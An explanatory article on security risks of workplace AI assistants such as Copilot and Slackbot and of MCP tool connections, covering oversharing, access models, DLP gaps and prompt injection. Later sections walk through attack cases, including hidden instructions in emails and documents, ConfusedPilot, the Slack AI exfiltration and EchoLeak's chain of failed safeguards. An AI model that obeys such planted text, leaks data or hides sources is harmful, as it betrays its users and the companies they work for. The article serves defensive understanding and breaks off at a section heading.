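# Security risks of workplace AI assistants that read messages and files and connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol

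## What does a workplace assistant read, and what does MCP add?

A workplace assistant is an AI assistant that a company runs for its staff and that can search their messages, mail and files. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slackbot, the assistant inside the chat platform Slack. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches the company's data, passes what it finds to a large language model, and returns an answer or carries out a task. Many assistants connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and use external tools and data. MCP also lets outside agents (AI systems from other suppliers) read and act inside the company's own platforms.

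Both uses raise security questions that older office software mostly did not. An assistant needs access to confidential material to be useful, but part of what it reads comes from people outside the company. Its language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's request from a sentence in someone's email. The possible harm depends on details such as whose access rights the assistant uses and which tools it can call.

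### From question to answer

Joan Pettifer, a fictional employee, looks after hospital customers at a company that makes laboratory freezers. Her workplace assistant can search her mailbox, a couple of dozen chat channels (some open to all staff, some private) and a shared drive full of contracts and price lists. It also has two MCP connections, one to the ticket system where customers report faults and one to the customer database. This morning she asks the assistant what her company promised Carrow Hospital about a late delivery.

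The employee must sign in before she can ask the assistant anything. She does this through her company's identity provider, the system that signs employees in to their applications. The sign-in identifies who is asking, and therefore whose access rights apply. For Copilot, Microsoft applies the customer's existing sign-in rules, including any that require a second proof of identity or a device that meets company policy.

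Copilot then searches through Microsoft Graph, the gateway to a company's mail, chats and documents in Microsoft 365. The index covers meanings as well as words, according to Microsoft's transparency note for Copilot, so when Joan types "late delivery", the search can find a message about a "delayed shipment". Companies can also use connectors to feed content from other services into Graph, so an assistant may be reading material from well beyond the mailbox even without MCP.

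Microsoft restricts Copilot to data that the signed-in user already has permission to access. The search can't show Joan the payroll folder unless someone has shared it with her, perhaps years ago and by accident.

The assistant then picks out the passages that look relevant and places them in the model's context, which is all the text the model has when it produces an answer or chooses an action. Microsoft calls this step grounding. For Joan's question, the context might hold the supplier's standing instructions for the assistant, her question, two emails from the hospital, a chat thread with the warehouse and a page of the contract. Joan typed only the question, and she will probably never see the rest in the form the model receives.

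The model writes an answer from this text, and the assistant returns it to her. Copilot also keeps the exchange in her chat history, where she can look it up or delete it. If an assistant has tools, the model can also produce a request for an action, such as a search of the ticket system or a reply to the hospital. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. These steps can repeat several times for a single question.

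### Instructions and data in one stream

Everything in the context reaches the model as a single sequence of text. Developers can mark where Joan's question ends and the hospital's email begins, and they train models to give those marks some weight. But the marks are also text, and nothing in how a model works forces it to treat the email as information and only Joan's question as a request.

This opens the way to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in the material it reads as if they came from its user. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) faults developers for combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. Current models, it says, "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between them.

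The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. The NCSC's technical director for platforms research therefore warned that defenders may never fully mitigate prompt injection and would do better to reduce its impact, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025).

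People outside the company can add text to several of the places Joan's assistant reads. Anyone who knows her email address can send her a message, and any customer can open a ticket. Her colleagues wrote most of the chats and the files on the shared drive, but documents from suppliers end up there too. Hostile text in any of these places can affect the assistant only after a search or a tool call brings it into the context. The damage then depends on what the assistant can reach and whether it can send data out.

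### What MCP adds

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released MCP on 25 November 2024. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source needed its own custom connection. With a shared standard, the maker of a ticket system can build one connector, and any AI application that supports MCP can use it. The project compares MCP to a "USB-C port for AI applications".

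An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications through MCP. The supplier of Joan's ticket system runs one, and her company's IT department runs another for the customer database. An MCP client is the part of an AI application that connects to a server. The current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), calls the whole application the host. The host has a separate client for each server, so Joan's assistant contains two. In practice, people often call the whole application a client.

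A tool is a function that the model can call, for example "search tickets" or "close ticket". Its definition contains a name, a specification of the inputs it accepts and, usually, a tool description: the text by which an MCP server tells a model what a tool does, and which the model reads. The sequence for Joan's question would go roughly like this:

1. Each client requests the list of tools from its server, and the assistant places the descriptions in the model's context.
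2. The model selects the customer lookup and fills in "Carrow Hospital". This is a tool call.
3. The client sends the call to the database's server, which runs the lookup and returns the hospital's record.
4. The record goes into the context. It contains an order number, and the model uses that number in a second call, this time to search the tickets.
5. The model writes its answer from the emails, the record and the tickets together.

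Joan's assistant, not a programmer, chose that order. Slack's *MCP overview* contrasts this with an ordinary programming interface, where a developer reads the documentation and writes code for particular requests. Under MCP, the agent finds out at run time which tools exist, and the same input can lead to different output on different runs. A security team can list the calls Joan's assistant is able to make, but it can't know beforehand which ones a given question will trigger.

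The Model Context Protocol documentation describes tools as "model-controlled" for this reason. It recommends that application developers should always let a person refuse a call, and should show users what a tool is about to receive. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, quotes the protocol's documentation as stating that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The agency also found that many implementations leave out authentication entirely.

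Under the specification, a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the full history stays with the host. So the ticket system's supplier shouldn't learn what is in Joan's customer database merely because both connect to the same assistant. But the host gathers the results from all its clients, so the model's context contains both the ticket and the customer record, and text from one server can influence what the model sends to the other. Tool descriptions can also influence this, since whoever runs a server writes them and the model reads them each time it considers that server's tools.

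Servers can be local or remote. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a local server runs on the user's own computer and typically serves one client, while a remote server runs as a network service and typically serves many. The choice determines where data goes and what a bad server could reach. A local server on Joan's laptop could have access to the files there. A remote server receives only what her assistant sends it, but that data goes to a machine outside her office. The NSA prefers local servers for private data, to reduce the risk of leakage.

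### How widely companies use it

Anthropic's first release of MCP supported local servers in its desktop application and included ready-made servers for several services, including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Support for remote servers came later. The protocol has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) count more than 2,500 contributors.

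The fifth release of the MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, mainly removes sessions. Each request now carries everything needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer. The release also tightens the rules for authorization, which the maintainers say takes up most of implementers' integration time (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, and that Claude's directory of connectors listed over 950 MCP servers. The maintainers' own announcement put monthly downloads higher, at close to half a billion. By late November, Anthropic was reporting more than 700 million monthly downloads and over 10,000 connectors available for Claude, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP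 Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026). The two connector counts probably don't cover the same thing, since a tenfold rise within four months seems too steep to be real.

Tool calls are a better measure of use than downloads, because automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. Without the January count, this ratio shows how fast use is growing but little about how large it is.

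### Calling out and letting in

Companies use MCP in two ways, and the risks differ. In one, the company's own assistant calls other services, as Joan's does with tickets and customer records. In the other, an outside agent connects to the company's platform through an MCP server and reads or acts there.

Either way, the connection usually depends on an access token, a credential that lets software use a service with specified rights, usually on a user's behalf. Joan approves the connection once, and the software then presents the token without ever needing her password. A token's scope is the set of actions or data it covers. For example, a token might allow its holder to read tickets but not close them.

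Slack acts as both an MCP server and an MCP client. It announced Slackbot's MCP client feature on 18 June 2026 (Slack, 2026), and soon afterwards demonstrated Slackbot using a ticket system during a simulated outage. Slackbot accepts only remote servers, and each employee can have up to five active at a time. For third-party tools, Slack requires the user's approval for both reading and writing, and offers the choices "allow once", "always allow" and "deny". Choosing "always allow" ends the prompts for that tool.

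Once an employee connects their own account, Slackbot can use every tool that the MCP server's developer built in. Administrators can restrict this access by server, by type of tool (read-only or write) or by individual tool, but only on Slack's Enterprise Grid and Enterprise+ plans. Smaller firms on the Pro or Business+ plan lack these controls but can still require approval before anyone installs an app.

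Slack's MCP server works in the opposite direction, giving outside assistants such as Claude and Perplexity tools to search messages and files, read a channel's complete history, send messages to any type of conversation, create channels and upload files. The assistant uses the token of the user who connects it, so it acts as that user. Slack has separate permission scopes for searching public channels, private channels, group messages and direct messages. It admits only apps from its marketplace and a company's own internal apps, lets administrators approve each one, and records the activity in audit logs. It also advises customers to be careful about connecting other MCP servers alongside its own, since these may have different security characteristics.

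The practical difference is who runs the model. When Slackbot queries Joan's ticket system, text from customers enters an assistant that her company chose and can configure. When she links an outside agent to Slack, passages from her channels enter the context of a model that another supplier runs. Her company's controls over the Slack connection let it decide which agents get access and with what scope, and see what they requested. Those controls don't cover what the agent then does with the text or which other servers it is connected to at the same time.

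## What can an in-house assistant reveal when nobody attacks it?

A workplace assistant can disclose confidential material even when its context contains no hostile text. How much it can disclose, and to whom, depends mainly on whose access rights it searches with. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack's own AI features use the rights of the employee who asks. Claude Tag, an assistant that Anthropic released for Slack in June 2026, has its own rights in shared channels, which an administrator sets and everyone in the channel can use.

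### Searching with the employee's own rights

Microsoft promises that Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view, and this promise covers Copilot's search index. The company's guidance of 18 August 2026 still includes the promise, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*. Slack's search interface for agents follows the same principle and returns only what the person running the query may see. Slackbot's MCP calls also run as the signed-in user, so the connected ticket system applies that user's permissions. Slack describes one sign-in method that uses a workspace-wide token not tied to any individual, but recommends it only for internal use and testing.

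Joan and her colleague therefore can't use their assistants to read each other's mailboxes. But the permission check only tests whether a user is on the list of people who may open a file, so it can't detect that the list is much longer than anyone intended.

Security staff use the term oversharing when employees have access to more files or messages than their work requires. It builds up through public links, sites once shared with the whole company, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft describes oversharing as one of the most common risks companies face when they deploy Copilot.

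Excessive file access matters more once there is an assistant, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose Joan has rights to 200,000 files and opens 30 of them a month. Even if she never opened the same file twice, she would need more than 550 years to see them all. Suppose also that she should never have had access to 200 of the files, such as salary sheets and a redundancy plan. If she opened files at random, she would come across one of the 200 about once every three years. In practice it would happen less often, because she opens the files that her work leads her to.

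Her assistant can search all 200,000 files by meaning every time she asks something. If the redundancy plan is the closest match to her question, it can turn up the same day. Her access rights haven't changed and Microsoft has kept its promise, but she can now reach far more of those files in practice.

Ordinary office search already covered the same files under the same rights, but Joan had to be looking, guess a word that appeared in the document, notice the result and open it. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals for the quarter and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. The employee is fictional, but the inherited-rights model would not prevent this if she had permission to view the file.

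Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, told John that the firm had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Bargury gave no count, and Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents. The explanation offered is still plausible: companies relied on the tedium of searching to deter curious staff, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired".

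### How common is oversharing?

Most of the published figures come from firms that sell ways to find or close excess access. They also measure different things.

Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) pooled data from some of the company's own customers in several industries, covering the first half of 2025. Help Net Security's *GenAI is exposing sensitive data at scale* reports that Copilot accessed nearly three million sensitive records per organization on average in those six months, and also reports just over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot. That is about a thousand records per interaction, so a "record" is probably a single entry in a file, not a whole document. The three million figure also doesn't separate improper access from proper access, such as a payroll clerk asking about payroll.

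Other firms measured what staff could open, whether or not anyone had opened it. Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* draws on assessments of hundreds of corporate Microsoft 365 environments and finds more than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee in a typical one. CPABC's *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI’s Impact on Data Security* cites a study by the security firm Varonis, in which 90% of organizations had sensitive files exposed to all employees through Copilot, with more than 25,000 exposed folders on average. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Cyera counted files and Varonis counted folders, each of which can hold thousands of files. Both firms sell products to fix this exposure, and companies that let a security vendor scan their systems may not be typical.

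The polling firm Centiment surveyed 850 IT and security leaders in seven countries in March 2026, according to Manchester Times' *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*. ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, commissioned the survey. HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that 29% of respondents said AI tools had already brought up sensitive internal data that should have been out of reach, and another 8% didn't know. Yet 93% were confident that their governance was ready for AI. The answers rely on memory and may include failures of other controls as well as oversharing.

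Some companies would be unable to check. *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a report by Thales, another security vendor, in which only 34% of organizations knew where all their data was.

It seems safe to believe that oversharing is widespread, since Microsoft agrees with the security vendors even though admitting the problem doesn't help it sell its own product. We know much less about how often employees actually learn something improper through an assistant. The ShareGate survey comes closest to an answer, but it relied on managers' answers rather than system records.

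### A dishonest colleague and a stolen account

Joan means no harm, but a colleague might. Suppose Piet, a salesman at her company, has accepted a job with a rival and is allowed to open the same 200,000 files. Before the assistant, he would have had to know where the valuable ones were or spend evenings browsing. Now he can ask which hospitals have contracts ending next year and what discount each one gets. He is allowed to open every file used in the answer, so the permission check doesn't stop him. The company might notice if it keeps a record of his questions and of what the assistant read, and someone looks at it.

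A thief who signs in with Joan's stolen account is in the same position, because the assistant then searches with her rights. The thief knows less than Piet does, having never heard of Carrow Hospital or seen how the shared drive is arranged, and so gains more from a tool that finds things by meaning. Say the company locks the account after an hour, and the thief needs a minute to read a file. Sixty files picked by browsing would be mostly dull. Sixty picked by an assistant would be those closest to the thief's questions. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

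Sign-in rules that require a second proof of identity or a company laptop can keep the thief out, but Piet can meet both requirements. Removing excess access rights limits what either of them can reach. If Joan and Piet could each open only the 5,000 files that their work plausibly needs, the assistant could not reveal the other 195,000 to anyone using their accounts. None of the oversharing figures counts insider theft or stolen accounts, so the reason to take these risks seriously is how the search works, not the number of recorded incidents.

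### Labels and data loss prevention rules

A company may want to keep some material out of the assistant's answers even for people who are entitled to read it. Microsoft customers do this by combining sensitivity labels with data loss prevention (DLP) rules. A sensitivity label is a mark, such as "Confidential", that a person or program attaches to a file or email. A DLP rule sets what the software does when it finds a given label or kind of content. For example, an administrator can write a rule that stops Copilot from using the content of anything labeled "Highly Confidential".

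Copilot can still cite a confidential item when it withholds the item's content. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) describes a test in which the writer sent an email about a made-up project with a confidential label, then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Withholding the content protects the text, but it offers less protection when a document's title reveals the secret.

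Other rules check what the user types. If a prompt contains a credit card number, for example, the rule can block the reply or stop Copilot from sending a web search based on the prompt.

Microsoft's documentation lists several gaps in this coverage. The label rules apply only to emails sent since 1 January 2025 and don't cover calendar invitations, and DLP can't scan a file that a user uploads into a prompt. A changed rule can take four hours to reach Copilot. According to the documentation, file protection applies only in Microsoft's own cloud storage, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all locations, including local devices, from mid-April 2026.

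Missing labels are probably a bigger problem than any of these. In the environments that Cyera assessed, 97% of sensitive data had no label, and about 40% of the file types in use could not carry one. Cyera sells labelling tools and so has reason to emphasize such numbers, but even if the true unlabelled share were half as large, label-based rules would miss much of the data they are meant to protect.

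### The confidential-email fault of early 2026

DLP rules can also fail when the labels are in place. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labelled confidential, although their DLP rules should have prevented it. Microsoft issued a service advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February. It blamed a code error that let Copilot pick up labelled items from Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was rolling out by 10 February, and Microsoft expected to finish by the 24th, according to Office 365 IT Pros.

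Microsoft later said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* carries the company's full statement, which conceded that Copilot had not behaved as intended but maintained that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Microsoft has not disclosed how many customers the fault affected.

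On access, Microsoft's statement is consistent with the inherited-rights model, because Copilot summarized emails in the user's own folders for that user. But the customers who wrote these rules had asked that Copilot not process the text at all. The user can then paste the summary into a document for people who never had access to the email.

Microsoft described the affected messages as written by the user. That may slightly understate the exposure, since TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that threads in those folders presumably also include mail from other people. Office 365 IT Pros asks why testing missed a folder as obvious as Sent Items, and whether the error was new or had always been there.

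### Correcting permissions, or hiding what they expose

The lasting remedy for oversharing is to review who can open what and remove access people don't need. Microsoft offers a weekly risk assessment of a company's 100 most active sites in SharePoint, its file-sharing system. It flags problems such as sensitive files without labels and links that work for anyone. In urgent cases, Microsoft advises administrators to restrict a site to a named group, and Copilot then shows the site's content only to that group. Removing excess access makes the assistant little less useful, except to people who needed more access than the reviewer thought.

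The work is slow, however. According to EPC Group, a consultancy that sells this work, the standard report supports access reviews of up to 1,000 sites a month, and administrators have to write scripts to go beyond that. Someone who knows the material still has to judge each site.

Microsoft has offered companies two ways to hide files from Copilot while they review permissions. One of these is Restricted SharePoint Search, which Microsoft described in *Announcing Restricted SharePoint Search*. An administrator picks up to 100 low-risk sites, and organization-wide search and Copilot cover only those sites, plus each user's own and previously opened files. In a company with thousands of sites, this excludes most of the content that makes an assistant useful.

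Microsoft closed this option to new users on 31 July 2026 and will switch it off on 31 January 2027, according to its *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026). Microsoft won't carry the settings over to the replacement, so if a company does nothing, Copilot may be able to search the hidden content again. Berry (2026) warns in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* that the replacement may also require an additional licence.

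That replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, lets the administrator mark risky sites to exclude, so their files stop appearing in Copilot and organization-wide search. Permissions don't change, so anyone who could already open a file, including Piet, can still browse to it and open it. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the setting can't cover employees' personal OneDrive storage, and it can take more than a week to have full effect on a site with more than 500,000 items.

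The same page cautions that overuse leaves Copilot with less to draw on and leads to "inaccurate or incomplete results". At first, users could still find files in an excluded site if they had recently worked on them, but Microsoft (2026) removed that exception in late July. If Joan's company excluded its contracts site, she could still open the Carrow Hospital contract, as she does every week, but her assistant could no longer find it to tell her what the company had promised about late delivery.

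### Giving the assistant rights of its own

Inherited access rights work well when one person questions an assistant, but poorly in a group chat. If Joan asks a question in a channel of twelve people and the answer draws on her files, her eleven colleagues may see material that only she is allowed to open. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a system that retrieves documents for a model must check the access lists for every user involved in the interaction. Under that rule, the answer could use only files that all twelve people are allowed to open.

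Anthropic chose another approach for Claude Tag, which lets anyone in a Slack channel tag Claude and hand it a task. In a channel, Claude acts under its own accounts. An administrator decides what those accounts can reach, such as a set of code repositories or a data warehouse, and can vary this by channel. Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity for all public channels in the workspace. In one-to-one direct messages, it uses the user's own account. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that when several people direct one assistant, no single person's permissions are always the right ones to apply.

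The guarantee therefore applies between channels. Claude can't use access the administrator granted to the legal channel when it is working in the engineering channel, and what it learns in a private channel stays there. Within a channel, though, everyone has the same access through Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that a member who has no access to a repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow Claude to do so.

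A week after the release, the security firm Tenable examined this design in *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026). It found no link between the Slack user who tags Claude and that user's permissions in the connected service, so channel membership becomes a form of access control. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which Tenable quotes, that anyone who joins a public channel gains whatever access the administrator has attached to it. If Joan's company connected its contracts to a public channel for hospital accounts, a new trainee, or a thief using the trainee's Slack account, could join and ask about any of them.

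Tenable also looked at which credentials the shared connections use. For GitHub, Claude has its own app with a list of permitted repositories. For services such as Google Drive, the connection reuses the credential of the administrator or owner who set it up. Anthropic confirms that Claude can reach whatever the connected account can reach, no matter who asks. An administrator who connects the drive with an everyday account instead of a dedicated one could therefore expose much of it to the channel.

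Tenable reported its observations on 30 June. Anthropic clarified the design the same day, and on 2 July confirmed that it had passed the comments on the setup process to its product team. Claude Tag was working as intended, so there was no flaw to patch. Tenable sells security products and describes Anthropic as a partner, but its account of the access model matches Anthropic's documentation.

By default, anyone in a channel where Claude is present can direct it, though the company can restrict this, and it searches all public channels, including those it hasn't joined. It doesn't search private channels, and it stays off in channels that include outside guests until an administrator turns it on, according to Anthropic.

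How much to connect is a matter of judgment, and the advice conflicts. Tenable recommends connecting the minimum for each channel and task. A post by Anthropic suggests that administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member has, which comes close to the participant-aware rule if someone keeps it up to date by hand. But the post also reports that the teams that benefit most grant broad access from the start.

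The two permission models have since become less distinct. On 24 September 2026, according to the notes *Claude Tag* on a personal website, Anthropic began letting Claude use a member's own connections for that member's requests in a channel. Claude asks for approval first, and nobody else can use those connections, but everyone in the channel can read the result. Members can choose to review every result before it posts, or only those that an automatic check flags as sensitive. Anthropic calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee" and notes that it doesn't consider whether others in the channel have the same access. Companies on the Enterprise plan can require members to review every result, but no company can turn the feature off entirely.

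Anthropic also plans an optional check under which Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it. That would stop the trainee from asking about contracts that are closed to trainees, but the trainee could still read the answer when Joan asks.

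## How can a message or document redirect the assistant?

Piet and the account thief had to sign in before they could misuse the assistant. A stranger may need only Joan's email address, because her assistant can search whatever arrives in her mailbox.

A message or document can redirect the assistant through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no direct access to the AI system writes something that it later reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by the NCSC's David C, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV to win approval from a recruiter's screening software.

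### A stranger's email in Joan's context

Suppose a stranger sends Joan an email about late deliveries to hospitals. Most of it is ordinary, but one passage, which may not be visible on her screen, is a request to send details of the discounts in her hospital contracts to an outside address.

The email has no effect until days later, when Joan asks the assistant what her company promised Carrow Hospital about a late delivery. The search retrieves the stranger's email as relevant and places it in the model's context, next to the contract and the hospital's real messages. The stranger never has to use the assistant, because Joan's question triggers the attack and the assistant opens the contract with her access rights.

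The model may follow the passage one time and ignore it the next. Even an attack that usually fails can succeed often if it gets enough attempts. Suppose the stranger emails all 500 employees, who together ask the assistant 5,000 questions a day. If the search retrieves the email for one question in 50, and the model follows the passage one time in ten, the attack succeeds ten times a day.

### Three conditions for data theft

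To steal data, an attacker needs more than an assistant that follows a malicious instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The third condition is an outbound path, which is any route data can take out of the system, such as a web request, a loaded image, a message or a tool call.

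Joan's assistant meets all three conditions. Her company could try to remove any one of them.

It could take away the private data by giving her a separate tool that summarizes new mail and can't open the contracts, the price lists or the customer database. The model might still follow the stranger's passage, but it would have no contracts to take discounts from. The mailbox would still be a risk because it holds private messages as well as hostile ones. The tool would have to handle each email separately to remove the first condition completely.

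Removing the untrusted text would mean excluding outside email from the search. That would keep the stranger's email from reaching the model, but it would also keep out the hospital's emails, which Joan was asking about. The company would also have to exclude customers' tickets and suppliers' documents, and it would still be trusting everyone on its own staff.

Without an outbound path, the model might still follow the passage's instructions and write the discounts into its answer, but only Joan would see them. Of the three changes, removing that path disrupts her work least, since she loses some links and images but can still ask about her mail.

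Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases in commercial AI products and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by closing the route by which data could leave. The model is still just as easy to mislead, so data can leak again through any other open route. MCP makes this harder to manage because users combine tools from different suppliers. The ticket system's supplier may see no danger in a tool that replies to customers, but in Joan's assistant it could send contract terms to anyone who has opened a ticket.

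### Harm without an outbound path

An attacker can mislead Joan without getting any data out. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Microsoft 365 Copilot with an invented company. A saleswoman who wanted to undermine her firm's sales in one region shared a false report saying that revenue there had collapsed. When her director asked about sales, Copilot presented the false report and the true one side by side, with links to both, which would probably have made the director suspicious.

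The false report worked once it contained instructions for the model. Copilot could then answer from that report alone, and another variation stopped it from citing its source. The saleswoman didn't need any rights over the true report. In another test, a document still affected Copilot's answers after its owner had deleted it.

Later versions of Copilot have the same problem. In July 2026 a Norwegian data scientist showed that hidden instructions in a Word file could make Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy those instructions into the finished document. Microsoft had released two patches, but neither fixed the underlying flaw, according to *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026).

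Email summaries are vulnerable in the same way. Forcepoint's *HTML payload hijacks email summarizer* describes a test with two versions of one email, one clean and one with hidden instructions. All ten summaries of the altered email included a false sum of money and left out the real deadline, while all ten summaries of the clean version were correct. Forcepoint, a security vendor, had deliberately made the summarizer vulnerable, so the results give little indication of how often a commercial product would fail.

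Criminals are now hiding instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails to employees. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analyzed. Its emails contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email written to make the assistant's summary include a false task to change a supplier's payment details. The firm didn't say how widespread the campaign was or how often the hidden text worked.

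Someone who would distrust an urgent warning emailed by a stranger may believe it when it appears in their assistant's summary. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* describes tests in which Copilot sometimes added an attacker's false security alert to an otherwise normal summary.

If the assistant has tools, the model can also take an action that Joan never requested, such as closing a hospital's fault report about a broken freezer. The freezer then stays broken, even though no data has leaked. Vulnerability ratings cover this kind of harm. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42893* (2026) lists a Copilot flaw with no effect on confidentiality and a high effect on integrity, which means the correctness of data.

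### Slack AI in August 2024

An early case in a widely used workplace product involved Slack AI, which answered questions using a company's Slack messages. The security firm PromptArmor found that text in a public channel could influence Slack AI's answers to another user, including answers that drew on that user's private channels. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, PromptArmor claimed that an attacker could "steal anything a user puts in a private Slack channel".

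The attack on Slack AI worked only if the attacker had an account in the same workspace and the victim asked Slack AI about the relevant material, then clicked a link in its answer. Clicking the link sent the data out of the workspace. PromptArmor demonstrated this with a secret key that a user had stored in a private channel. The hostile message had to be in a public channel, where colleagues could find it, but SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* notes that a channel with one member might easily escape attention.

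PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Slack replied five days later that it saw insufficient evidence of a vulnerability. It explained that every member of a workspace can search messages in public channels and that "this is intended behavior". PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day.

Slack (2024) wrote in its public statement that the issue arose "under very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. The statement didn't name PromptArmor or explain what the patch changed.

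Slack's first reply was right about access, since the attacker's message was public and the victim was entitled to read both that message and the key. But Slack didn't address the next step, in which the assistant combined the two and produced a link that took the key outside the company.

PromptArmor also warned that Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded files. An attacker without an account might therefore be able to carry out the same attack if an employee downloaded a malicious document and shared it in Slack. PromptArmor had not tested this.

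### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws). Unlike the Slack attack, exploiting EchoLeak did not require the attacker to have an account or the victim to click anything.

The attacker only had to send an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls the attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to click or do anything else with the attacker's message. The victim did have to use Copilot, and its search had to retrieve the email, but an ordinary work question was enough. Aim Labs also found ways to make the search more likely to retrieve it.

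Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats to answer the question.

Microsoft had several safeguards against this kind of theft, and four failed together. A classifier, a program trained to recognize injected instructions, let the email through. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers didn't cover every kind of link. The browser loaded images only from a list of trusted sites, but the list included a Microsoft service that could relay a request to an outside server. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the attack got it to omit the hostile email, so the victim had little reason to suspect anything. If the classifier or the link filter had worked, no data would have left. With a stricter list of sites, the attacker would have needed the victim to click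 a link.

*EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), dates the first repair work to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before then. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025.

Microsoft rated the severity of the Copilot vulnerability at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to the record kept by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Both rated the effect on confidentiality as high. Most of the gap exists because Microsoft judged that the damage extended beyond Copilot to systems under separate control, while the US database judged that it didn't.

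Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. In the same record, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. That is probably true, but the claim rests largely on Microsoft's own checks, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and victims would have seen little sign of a theft.

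Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click exploit of its kind in a production system. "Real-world" here means it worked against a product in use, not that a criminal used it. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile document or could extract only limited data. Willison had already collected many researcher demonstrations of this general type of data theft, so EchoLeak was new in how little the victim had to do.

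### Why access rights did not stop EchoLeak

The attack never broke Microsoft's promise that Copilot shows users only what they may already view. According to the case study, Copilot could read the victim's emails and the files that the victim could open. If the victim had been Joan, the permission check would have correctly let Copilot read the Carrow Hospital contract, because she had permission to read it.

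The failure came later, when text from the contract was sent in a request to a stranger's server. The link filter and the list of trusted sites, rather than the permission check, were the safeguards for that step, and both had gaps.

Removing Joan's excess access would still have limited the loss, since the stranger could reach only what she could open. But the stranger could still have reached the contracts and price lists she needs for her job, which are probably what a competitor would want most.

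### "Scope violation" or confused deputy?

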